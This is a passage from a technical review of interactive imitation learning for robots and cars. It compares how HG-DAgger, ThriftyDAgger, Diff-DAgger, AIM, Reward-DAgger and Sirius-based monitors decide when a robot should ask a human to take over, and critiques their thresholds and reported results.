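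The choice of starts may also have made the distinction easy. The starts came from a strip 12 metres wide, but the two lanes together measure 6 metres, so half of the strip lies off the road. A policy that learned from a driver who kept to the road will probably have high doubt there, and being off the road is already one of the two failures that the test counts. As printed, the conditions also put the next car in both lanes less than 8 metres ahead, which the training layout could not produce. That may be a misprint, but it leaves the difficulty of the starts unclear.

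A second check used a policy trained on a real test car. Kelly and colleagues divided the area around the car into small cells and marked each one as safe if the policy's doubt there was below the threshold, or dangerous if it was above. They compared these risk maps with the true layout, in which every point off the road or inside another car counted as occupied. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure of accuracy they tried. In the layout they illustrate, a moderately higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked open road as dangerous.

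They add that occupied space is only a proxy for danger. A point one metre behind a stationary car is free, but a car that reaches it at 5 metres per second can no longer stop in time to avoid a collision. The car has to ask for help before it reaches such a point, and the maps do not test whether it does.

The last test ran the policies in a real car that drove past simulated obstacles. Over five layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each covered about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy's true rate were one collision per kilometre, it would still drive a kilometre without a collision about 37 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues caution that so little data limits the statistical significance of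 the result, which they treat as a reason for further trials. The drives also did not test the threshold, which had no part in controlling the car.

### What the threshold would miss as a gate

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess a trained policy. They left it to future work to switch automatically to a more cautious controller when doubt is high. A threshold that separates good starting states from bad ones on average could still be a poor trigger for that switch.

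One reason is that the threshold is a mean, so many of the readings used to calculate it can lie below it. In the invented log, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.14 are all below 0.15, so a gate set at 0.15 would have left the robot in control at three of the last four takeovers. These would be misses unless doubt had passed 0.15 earlier in the run. The takeover at 0.22 is like the one in the cup record, where uncertainty had reached 0.19 one step before the person stepped in, so the gate would have triggered a request for help slightly before the person acted.

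A gate set at the lowest of the four readings, 0.11, would catch all four takeovers. A designer can't tell from the log how many false alarms it would raise, because HG-DAgger records doubt only at takeovers. Counting them would also require readings from ordinary driving.

Data from real drivers show that loosening a warning threshold to miss fewer takeovers can sharply increase false alarms. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests a different warning score on 308 takeovers. One threshold caught 102 takeovers, 61 of them at least a second early, and gave false alarms in 2.3 percent of the comparison windows. A looser threshold caught 176 but gave false alarms in 10 percent of the windows.

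The threshold is also meant for the final policy but comes from earlier ones, because the final retraining takes place after the last logged takeover. That retraining adds data from the situations in which people took over, which should lower doubt there. If doubt falls further than the danger does, the old threshold is too high for the final policy, and a gate that uses it would ask for help too rarely.

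More formal methods have the same difficulty. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets its threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores from an initial policy. If later scores behaved like the earlier ones, a known share of them would fall below the threshold. The paper treats this guarantee only as an idealised reference, because the policy changes during training and successive states in a run depend on each other.

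Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, did build an automatic gate from ensemble variance, for a robot arm that handles laboratory glassware. The gate hands over to a rule-based controller, not a person. They set the thresholds from successful runs, for example at the 95th percentile of the variance readings. In simulation with five networks, the best threshold for each task raised success from 63.7 to 98.3 percent for picking up and placing an object, but only from 51.7 to 60.0 percent for inserting a vial into a rack. The gate missed some of the remaining failures, such as a vial sitting badly in the rack, because the variance never crossed the threshold.

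### Other ways to set the threshold

Confidence-Based Autonomy, an older method, takes its thresholds from demonstrations instead of takeovers. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, have the robot pause and ask for a demonstration in either of two cases:

- The situation is unfamiliar. Its distance from the nearest recorded demonstration is more than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour.
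- The choice of action is ambiguous. The classifier's confidence in its action is below the average confidence of the mistakes it made on held-out demonstrations.

The distance test is included because a classifier can be very confident in an empty region surrounded by data. Kelly and colleagues call the factor of three ad hoc. The confidence threshold is also a mean, so it has the same weakness as theirs. The robot would have acted on every known mistake for which its confidence was above average. Chernova and Veloso mention the maximum as a more cautious choice.

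They compared five ways of collecting demonstrations on a simulated highway with moving traffic, where the robot could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. One of the two researchers was the only teacher.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Share of time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what the robot needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
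| Robot, with one threshold set by hand | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes after they happened | 547 | 0% |
| Robot with calculated thresholds, plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

Calculating thresholds instead of setting one by hand halved the number of demonstrations. But the robot stopped asking for help while it still spent 1.9 percent of the time in contact with other cars, because it was confident in the actions that led to these collisions. Only the two methods in which a teacher watched and corrected mistakes eliminated the collisions. The robot's requests were still useful during training, when combining them with corrections resulted in 188 collisions, compared with 278 for corrections alone.

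HG-DAgger's doubt score builds on *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which lets the policy act only if the ensemble's variance is below one limit and the policy's action differs from the expert's by less than another. The second condition requires the expert to supply an action at the same moment as the policy. The programmed experts in the paper's simulations could do this easily, but a person would have to keep supplying actions without being in control.

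In one experiment, they balanced a simulated pendulum over six rounds of training and repeated this 30 times. A variance limit of 0.001 alone led to no failures, while both limits they tried on the difference in actions led to some. They fixed these limits in advance. In another experiment, they searched for limits that let the policy act in a set share of situations, but they say this search is not practical for more complex problems.

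Menda and colleagues say they have no method for choosing the limits, and point to HG-DAgger as a first one. The choice matters greatly. In a test in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), an uncertainty threshold of 0.03 made EnsembleDAgger ask for help 70 to 80 percent of the time from the first episode. Menda and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule equates safety with familiarity, an assumption that HG-DAgger inherits.

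A more recent method, *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses what the person does after a takeover. It sets the initial threshold at a quantile of a different novelty score, measured on successful runs, and adjusts it after each request. If the expert's first movements undo the robot's last ones, the request probably came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If there was nothing to undo and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early, so the method raises it. This addresses late requests better than a mean of takeover readings does. But if the robot never asks for help during a run, the threshold stays the same, even if the run fails.

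### Stationary cars and moving ones

In every HG-DAgger test, the obstacles were stationary cars, as in training, and only their positions were new. The results show that doubt can distinguish some positions among such cars from others. They do not show whether doubt would rise for a different kind of hazard, such as a car that pulls out. On the real test track, the team had to halt the drive when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. None of the policy's seven input numbers described pedestrians, so a pedestrian could not have raised doubt.

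Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe two errors from a driving simulator. In one run, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the human supervisor judged that a takeover was necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its fixed threshold. In another run, with a better-trained policy, the variance was above the threshold on a curve that the supervisor thought the policy could handle. They chose these two moments to motivate a rival method, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how often.

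## Asking by novelty and risk: ThriftyDAgger and later robot trials

Kelly and colleagues measured doubt but never used it to control the car. Other researchers have built gates that stop the policy and call for a person, and have tested them on simulated and physical robots. One of these gates, ThriftyDAgger, combines a measure much like doubt with an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail. It is a standard baseline for later methods.

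### Predicting disagreement

A simple gate has the robot ask for help when it is about to do something the expert would not do. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to predict when this would happen. They compared the policy's action with the expert's in recorded situations and labelled a situation unsafe if the squared difference was above a fixed threshold. The network predicts this label without consulting the expert, and their method, SafeDAgger, hands over control whenever the network predicts "unsafe".

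The expert was a rule-based program in a racing simulator, and the comparison covered steering but not braking. A policy that kept straight at full speed would have counted as safe even if the expert kept straight and braked for an obstacle.

SafeDAgger returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference is small again, which can lead to many short takeovers. In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues changed the rule for returning control. While the person is in control, the system compares the person's actual action with the policy's proposal, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Thermostats use the same method, called *hysteresis*, to avoid switching on and off too often. In three simulated walking and running tasks, with trained programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger switched control 60 percent less often than SafeDAgger. On a physical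 robot that smoothed fabric, it again switched 60 percent less often and also succeeded more often.

In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues object to measuring risk by how much the policy's action differs from the person's. Suppose the cup is 20 cm from its shelf. The policy would move it forward 4 cm, and the person would first lift it 3 cm. The two actions end 5 cm apart, but either is a fine way to begin. At the edge of the shelf, a difference of half a centimetre can decide whether the rim catches. Any threshold low enough to flag that difference would also flag the harmless 5 cm one.

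### How ThriftyDAgger decides

ThriftyDAgger calculates two scores at every step. Its novelty score comes from five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the human data. Each network proposes an action, and the score is the variance of the five proposals, averaged over the action's components, such as sideways movement and rotation.

The risk score comes from a *Q-function*, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Only reaching the goal counts as a good result here, so

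Q(s, a) = average of γ^k

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where k is the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal, and a run that never reaches it contributes 0. The discount γ is 0.9999, so time hardly matters. If the robot reaches the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, and takes 100 steps each time, Q is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 and the risk is 0.21.

A network learns Q from pairs of successive steps. It is trained to output 1 at the goal and, at every other step, γ times its own estimate for the next step, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal. The training data include runs in which the policy works alone, ten of them after every 2,000 steps in the main simulated task. These runs contain the failures that a takeover would have interrupted. The risk score therefore needs data beyond an intervention record, and collecting that data may be unacceptable where a failure can hurt someone.

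The gate has different rules for the two directions:

- The robot asks for help if its novelty score is above one threshold or its risk score is above another.
- The person gives control back when two conditions hold together: the policy's proposed action is close to the person's, and the risk is below a lower threshold.

The method calculates these four thresholds from past data. The user chooses a *request budget* α, the share of steps on which the robot should ask. The two thresholds for asking are the (1 − α)-quantiles of past scores, the values that a share α of the scores exceed. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 past situations, each threshold lies just below the ten highest scores. For returning control, the risk threshold is the median of past risk scores, and the limit on the difference between actions is the average difference in situations where the person was in control. The method recalculates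 the thresholds for asking after every run.

Using the median makes takeovers long, because the person keeps control until the robot is back in the less risky half of its past situations. The budget also applies to novelty and risk separately. With α at 1 percent, the measured rates were 1.15 percent for novelty and 0.79 percent for risk, so the combined rate could reach nearly twice α.

### Peg insertion, block stacking and cable routing

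In the main simulated task, a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder. Behavioural cloning got 45 demonstrations. The other methods all started with the same 30, then trained for 10,000 steps. During this training, a person at a keyboard took over when the gate triggered a handover or, in HG-DAgger, when the person judged it necessary. The table excludes the 2,687 human actions in the shared demonstrations.

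| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Takeovers in training | Human actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24/100 | – | – | 1,317 (extra demonstrations) |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 87 | 936 |
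| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 84 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, with 73 successes in 100 runs against 57 for HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that the gate picks moments at least as informative as those an expert would pick. But the person also supplied 2.4 times as many actions under ThriftyDAgger as under HG-DAgger, so the policy may be better because it had more human data. The choice of moments does matter to some extent, since LazyDAgger succeeded twice as often as behavior cloning with 996 added human actions, while cloning had 1,317 from ordinary demonstrations.

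In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger showed no advantage over HG-DAgger, which relies on the person to judge when to intervene. ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger 56, although the person supplied 4,196 actions for ThriftyDAgger and only 2,858 for HG-DAgger.

The column with help is more useful for deciding when a robot should ask. The two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger trained policies that each succeeded 49 times in 100 without help. With help available, the version that relied on risk succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, and the version that relied on novelty succeeded in 18. Either policy would be expected to succeed in about 10 of 20 runs without help, so asking for help based on risk alone rescued few runs. The task used the same ring and cylinder as in training.

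The full method succeeded in all 20 runs, only two more than novelty alone, and that difference could easily be chance. A system that fails one run in ten on average would still succeed in all 20 about 12 percent of the time. During training, which had more runs, ThriftyDAgger and its supervisor completed 76 of 86, while the person who watched throughout under HG-DAgger completed all 83. The simulator paused until the person pressed a key, so a slow response did no harm.

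In the physical trial, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by small camera images. Cloning never succeeded. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger's in 10, and with help both succeeded in all 15. ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions in training, 347 against 301, though it interrupted the person slightly less often, 27 times against 31. The software blocked any movement that would bring the robot within a centimetre of the centre of a peg. This removed the most obvious danger in the task, though the robot could still get stuck or lose its way.

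Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once, which tests the burden on the supervisor more than the accuracy of the robots' requests for help.

### What a request budget fixes

With a budget, the user doesn't have to guess a threshold on a scale that is hard to interpret. But the budget sets how often the robot would have asked for help in the past, not how much danger it accepts.

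Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 steps at each of two sites, and α = 0.01, so the threshold is set where ten steps have a higher risk. At the first site the shelf is empty, and the threshold is 0.30. At the second the shelf is full of glasses. Forty steps there have a risk above 0.60, and ten of those are above 0.80. With the old threshold, the robot would ask for help on at least forty steps. If it recalibrates on the second site's data, the threshold rises to 0.80, and the robot continues alone through thirty steps at which it estimates a 60 to 80 percent chance of failure. The supervisor gets ten requests, as at the first site, but many more glasses break than with the old threshold.

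The novelty threshold behaves the same way. When a robot moves to a strange building, its networks may disagree almost everywhere, so at first it will ask for help constantly. As the new scores enter the pool, the threshold rises until only the most novel 1 percent of situations trigger a request. The rest of the building then counts as normal, even if the robot has learned nothing about its dangers. This would happen gradually, because ThriftyDAgger keeps its old scores in the pool, and retraining on the person's actions would also lower some of the new scores as the robot learned. But the rule doesn't distinguish a drop in requests caused by learning from one caused by the higher threshold.

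In a very safe setting, the robot instead asks for help too often. There is always a top 1 percent of situations, so even a robot that no longer makes mistakes will keep asking.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. They used a budget of 1 percent in all their main trials and left the effect of changing it to later work. Lowering it at night makes sense for staffing, but the robot would then take larger risks for reasons unrelated to the hazards around it. A safer design would also set a fixed limit on risk, let requests exceed the budget when the limit requires it, and have the robot stop and wait if no operator is free. The fixed limit only works if a risk value of 0.30 means the same thing throughout a task.

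### A risk score that drifts

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained ThriftyDAgger as a comparison for their own monitor, which did better. They observed that ThriftyDAgger's Q-values tended to rise as the robot made progress, so a fixed threshold led to more false alarms at the start of a task and more misses towards the end.

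Some of this drift may be correct. Suppose the robot grasps the ring in 80 percent of attempts and, once it holds the ring, places it 90 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing is 72 percent at the start, so the risk is 0.28, and the risk falls to 0.10 after the grasp. With a threshold of 0.25, the robot asks for help at the start of every run, before anything has gone wrong. If the ring later begins to wedge against the cylinder and the chance of success falls from 90 to 78 percent, the risk more than doubles to 0.22, but the robot does not ask because the risk is still below the threshold.

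If Liu and colleagues kept the original γ, discounting changes Q by less than 0.02 over a whole run of 175 steps, which is too little to explain the drift. The remaining explanations are the difficulty still ahead in the task and errors in the learned score, and they do not say how much each contributes. Comparing the risk with its usual value at the same stage of the task would help with the difficulty still ahead but not with errors in the score.

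Liu and colleagues also found a problem with the novelty score. The networks disagreed when the gripper was about to close or open, because the demonstrations varied at those points, so the gate raised many false alarms there. They report both problems as observations, without giving rates.

### Diff-DAgger: one policy, several good actions

A general weakness of ensembles is that their variance can be high at a familiar point. If half of the demonstrations go left around an obstacle and half go right, some networks may output a left turn and others a right turn. The variance is then high even though both turns are good.

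Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid this by drawing the score from a single *diffusion policy*. Such a policy trains on demonstrated action sequences to which the training program has added random noise, and learns to predict what it must remove to recover the original. To act, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step, which lets it settle on left or right instead of an average of the two. The gate uses the training error of this process:

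1. The policy generates a sequence of actions for the current situation.
2. The system adds fresh noise to that sequence 512 times and measures how badly the network predicts what to remove.
3. It compares the average error with the errors on the training data. In most tasks the threshold is the 99th percentile.
4. If the error is above the threshold for a set number of checks in a row, usually two, the robot asks for help.

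The sequence that goes left and the one that goes right should both have low error, because both resemble demonstrations. This method sets its threshold from human demonstrations, whereas ThriftyDAgger uses the robot's own past runs. Moving to a more dangerous building therefore does not raise the threshold by itself, although retraining on the new takeovers can. The drawback is that nothing limits how often the robot asks.

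To test the gate, Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each one 100 times in simulation without help, and recorded whether the gate would have asked for it. In the table, a miss is a failed run in which the gate would not have asked for help, and a false alarm is a successful run in which it would have.

| Task | Diff-DAgger: misses / false alarms | ThriftyDAgger: misses / false alarms | EnsembleDAgger: misses / false alarms |
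|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 12% / 23% | 5% / 79% | 19% / 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 17% / 8% | 0% / 98% | 0% / 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 0% / 48% | 42% / 34% | 71% / 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 32% / 18% | 74% / 69% | 78% / 73% |

The two pushing experts were programs that preferred to turn the object in opposite directions. With both as teachers, the two ensemble gates raised fewer false alarms than on the other tasks but missed many failures. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because the diverging demonstrations already made the variance high in the training data, which left the gates insensitive to unfamiliar situations. With one expert, ThriftyDAgger missed no failures, but only because it asked for help in nearly every run. Lee and colleagues write that their method misses far fewer failures than the others across tasks, but this does not hold against ThriftyDAgger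 in the first two rows. In those rows, their method does better by raising far fewer false alarms.

The last row contains at least one error each for ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. Overall accuracy must lie between the share of failed runs that the gate catches and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. ThriftyDAgger's printed accuracy on this task, 0.21, is lower than both shares (0.26 and 0.31), and EnsembleDAgger's is higher than both. All three gates also used the same quantile, and a different setting might have given ThriftyDAgger fewer false alarms but more misses.

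In the one run illustrated for each method, the robot using Diff-DAgger asked for help at 9.1 seconds, after the charger began to slip from the gripper. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot kept trying to plug the charger in and asked at 14.7 seconds, after the charger had fallen. With EnsembleDAgger, it never asked, and the run ended at the 25-second limit.

Policies trained with Diff-DAgger's requests also performed better when running without help. On the camera-based plugging task, they succeeded in 84 percent of runs, against 47 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 49 percent for plain cloning with the same number of demonstrations. On a physical arm, with a human supervisor, they stacked cubes in 16 of 20 runs, against 12 for cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 19 of 20, against 16 for cloning. The physical trials did not include ThriftyDAgger.

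In all these runs, Lee and colleagues kept the objects and surroundings of the training data and changed only the starting positions. The slipping charger shows that the diffusion error can rise when a familiar task goes wrong, but they did not test the robot with a new kind of object or danger.

### AIM: learning from the decision to intervene

Ensemble variance and diffusion error both depend on how familiar a situation is, and neither learns directly from when a person steps in. Cai and colleagues built AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) to do that. It starts with one or two runs in which the expert decides when to take over. A network then learns a *proxy value*, a score that should be high where the expert would step in:

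- In each situation where the expert acted, the expert's own action gets the label −1.
- The policy's action in the same situation gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount.
- A further training term ties the score at each step to a slightly discounted score at the next, so that a high value spreads back to the steps that lead up to a mistake.

The last term lets the robot ask for help before it goes wrong. Removing it lowered the trained driving policy's success rate from 82 to 57 percent. As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions get +1, and the scores fall.

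The threshold is again a quantile, set so that 5 percent of the scores from the robot's past situations exceed it. Falling scores alone would therefore not reduce requests, because the threshold falls with them. Cai and colleagues, however, report that the expert's share of control shrinks over time. This could be because takeovers get shorter, since AIM returns control when the two actions are close, or because new situations score lower than the old ones in the pool. The criticism of the budget rule also applies here, because the threshold is relative to the robot's own past, regardless of the danger.

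Each method got 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in a driving simulator with heavy traffic. AIM's policy completed 82 percent of test drives on roads it had not trained on, close to the expert's 84 percent. HG-DAgger reached 61 percent, EnsembleDAgger 60 and ThriftyDAgger 58. In a simple maze of rooms and doors, AIM reached 63 percent with about 400 expert steps, and ThriftyDAgger reached 42 percent with 2,000. These figures are averages over five training runs, using the best version of the policy from each.

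When the expert braked hard or turned sharply, AIM's policy differed from the expert's action less often during training than the policies of the other two robot-gated methods. On a straight test road with cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole stretch.

The main difficulty is that the expert was a trained network rather than a person. In the opening runs, it took over whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. AIM assumes the same rule when it labels its data, so the experiment gave it experts that behaved as the method expects. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real supervisors respond more to stalled progress than to the quality of the current action. A person may also tolerate a large difference on an open road but react to a small one beside a cyclist, an objection that also applies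 to SafeDAgger. Cai and colleagues list the lack of human participants among their limitations.

The drives on unfamiliar roads did not test the requests either, because the policy drove with nobody to ask. The results show that AIM's requests produced good training data, but not whether the gate would have called for help at the right moments on a new road.

### Reward-DAgger: watching for progress

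Stalled progress is what the newest of these methods looks for. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, take the gate out of the policy altogether. Their system sends the camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block", to a large pretrained model called Robometer. The model estimates how far the task has advanced, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate monitors this estimate in two ways:

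- Over the last 75 steps, it checks for a drop. The estimates must have fallen almost without interruption, and by at least 0.05 in total.
- Over the last 225 steps, it checks for a standstill. The estimates must have no upward trend.

To measure the trend, the system ranks the estimates by size and calculates how strongly the ranks correlate with time. The result is +1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. The drop test requires a value below −0.9, and the standstill test requires a value below 0. The system asks for help if either test is met.

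This design avoids several of the problems above. The gate does not compare the robot's action with anyone else's, so it can handle tasks that have several good solutions. The thresholds also stay fixed when the policy improves or the surroundings change. The two tests respond to changes in the estimate over time, so they need a score that rises with progress.

In a simulated comparison, the student policy attempted each of four household tasks 200 times. Li and colleagues used 50 of the runs to train the rival gates that needed training, and evaluated all the gates on the rest. They scored each gate by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs in which it triggered a request for help and the share of successful runs in which it did not. They tried many settings for each method, whereas Lee and colleagues had compared the methods at one setting. Reward-DAgger's best setting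 reached at least 0.96 on every task, higher than the best of ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other methods. Reward-DAgger had more settings to choose from, with 3,600 combinations of thresholds and window lengths against 43 settings for each rival, although the researchers chose the settings on one part of the runs and scored them on another.

The gate also had to wait longer to be more accurate. On one task with a 40-second time limit, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 when it triggered, on average, about 7 seconds into a failing run (18 percent of the limit). To reach 0.95, it needed about 16 seconds (39 percent). At 20 steps per second, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and each test begins only when its window is full, so with this setting the robot can't ask for help in the first 3.75 seconds.

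Li and colleagues then tested whether a setting chosen on some tasks works on others. When they applied a setting tuned on three tasks to a fourth, balanced accuracy did not fall on average, but the setting triggered about 7 percent later than one tuned for that task. Tuning on a single task was less reliable and lowered accuracy by 5 points on average.

They took one setting from simulation and used it unchanged on a physical arm, with four tasks and a human supervisor. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded without help, before training and after two rounds of takeovers.

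| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 13 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 15 | 18 | 16 | 16 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much with 20 runs. The basket task is the most relevant here because Li and colleagues call it out-of-distribution, meaning that Robometer had trained on examples close to the other three tasks but not to this one. They also report a *return on human effort*, the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of runs with a takeover. After the last round, it was 0.769 for Reward-DAgger, 0.773 for Diff-DAgger and 0.563 for ThriftyDAgger.

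With only 20 runs, one can work back from these values to the counts behind them, and only one combination fits each:

| Gate, basket task | Successes alone | Runs with a request | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-DAgger | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| Diff-DAgger | 16 | 2 | 17 |

Reward-DAgger and Diff-DAgger have nearly the same return on effort but made different errors. Reward-DAgger asked for help in both of the runs that would have failed, and also in four that succeeded. Diff-DAgger asked only twice and rescued one of its four failing runs. If a failure is much worse than an unnecessary request, Reward-DAgger is clearly preferable, but return on effort doesn't show this difference. The counts also fit poorly with the researchers' remark that Reward-DAgger rarely interrupts a successful run. An annotator judged whether a person could still have saved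 the task at the moment of the request, and a "yes" counted as a success even though nobody took over.

The progress model had not seen the basket task, but the task was the easiest of the four for the robot's policy and contained no new danger. The task shows that the gate can detect a familiar kind of failure, such as a dropped or stuck object, in an unfamiliar task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gate reacts only after evidence of a failure appears, which makes it a poor fit for high-risk work or for failures that are hard to undo. In the example of the pan of hot oil under the shelf, the progress estimate rises as the cup moves steadily towards its place. Unless the model happens to treat the pan as an obstacle to the task, nothing triggers a request for help until the cup has fallen in.

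## Predicting human takeovers: Sirius and its monitors

A log of takeovers can also be used to train a classifier that recognises the situations in which people step in. HG-DAgger takes a single number from each takeover, and AIM learned from takeovers by a program. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, trained their monitors on takeovers by human operators. They developed these monitors from Sirius, which never asks for help.

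### Sirius: weighting the record

In Sirius, a person watches every run from start to finish and takes over with a hand controller when the robot does something undesirable. The log of these takeovers has one purpose, which is to train a better policy. Liu and colleagues sort each recorded step into one of four classes:

- Demonstration: a step from the runs that a person performed before the robot started work.
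- Intervention: a step that the person controlled during a takeover.
- Pre-intervention: one of the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover.
- Robot: any other step that the robot controlled.

The policy trains by behavioural cloning, except that each step has a weight w. Training maximises the average of w · log π(a | s), and the weight depends only on the step's class c:

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here P(c) is class c's share of the log, and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for interventions and to zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. In an invented log of 10,000 steps, the weights would be as follows.

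| Class | Steps | Share of log | Share in training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Intervention | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-intervention | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot | 5,500 | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

One step of human correction counts as much as about 14 ordinary robot steps. Giving corrections a half share comes from an earlier method, Intervention Weighted Regression, which puts everything outside the interventions into one class. Liu and colleagues tried other shares on two simulated tasks, and success was highest at one half. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data. Removing the special treatment of any one class also lowered success.

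The main trials covered two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two physical ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each round lasted until the takeovers had supplied a third as many steps as the original demonstrations. After three rounds, the Sirius policy had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on physical robots. These figures are for the policy working alone, and every run succeeded when a person watched and corrected it.

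Risk is hard to learn from a log in which every run succeeds. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that estimates the long-term value of each action from the same data, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task, 0.25 for intervention steps and −0.25 for pre-intervention steps. It did poorly, which they attribute partly to the lack of failed runs. ThriftyDAgger's risk score also requires failed runs, which it gets by letting the robot fail. A takeover, by contrast, marks a point where a person expected trouble, even in a run that succeeded.

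Their advice on which runs to store is better suited to training the policy than to training a monitor. On the nut task, they cut a log of more than 3,000 runs to 500 and compared five rules for what to discard. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything. But a monitor would learn what normal operation looks like from those same runs.

The share of steps controlled by the human fell from round to round, but this measure excludes the human's monitoring, which stayed constant. Liu and colleagues keep the same arrangement in the extended 2024 journal version.

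### A monitor trained on the steps before a takeover

In 2023, Liu and colleagues added a monitor so that the person would no longer have to watch constantly. Its examples of failing behaviour were the pre-intervention steps, which Sirius ignores when training the policy.

The monitor works in a *latent space*, where a list of numbers stands for the camera images and the position of the arm. It has four parts:

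- An encoder turns what the robot senses into such a list.
- The policy chooses an action from the list.
- A dynamics model takes recent lists and the action, and predicts the next list.
- A classifier estimates whether a list belongs to a failing situation.

The researchers train the encoder, policy and dynamics model together, then freeze the latent space and train the classifier on it. Because the policy can act on predicted lists as well as real ones, the system can simulate the next steps of a run without moving the arm. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the result, and the policy picks the next action from that prediction. The dynamics model contains a random element, so repeating the process gives a range of possible futures.

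The classifier has three classes: failing (the pre-intervention steps), normal robot operation, and human intervention. Interventions have their own class because they often happen in situations similar to failures. In the cup record, the rim is against the shelf edge at step 6 and is still there at step 7, just after the person takes over. With only two classes, step 6 would count as failing and step 7 as normal, although the images are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues found that separating the interventions made the classifier more accurate.

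At each step of a run, the monitor does the following:

1. It generates 200 futures, each 10 steps long.
2. It measures how far the predicted situations lie from their nearest neighbours in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above 0.06, the situation is out-of-distribution, and the robot asks for help.
3. Otherwise, it applies the classifier to the futures and averages the results. If the average is above 0.6, the current step counts as failing.
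4. If 5 of the last 10 steps count as failing, the robot asks for help.

After a request for attention, the person starts watching and decides whether to take over. Any takeover provides new labels for the next round.

The averaging in step 3 is a drawback when one outcome is much worse than the others. If the classifier gives each future a yes or no, and 40 of the 200 futures end with a broken cup, the average is 0.2. The step does not count as failing, even though the model predicts a one-in-five chance of breakage. The classifier would have to flag more than 120 futures for the step to count as failing. The vote in step 4 reduces false alarms but delays the request for help. At the original Sirius robot's pace of about 7.5 actions per second, the monitor looks 1.3 seconds ahead, and a request comes at least half a second after the first failing step.

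Liu and colleagues call this part a failure classifier, but it learns from takeovers rather than failed runs, so the robot never has to fail to produce training data. People must watch the whole first round, because the classifier has no labels before then.

### Success with the monitor on duty

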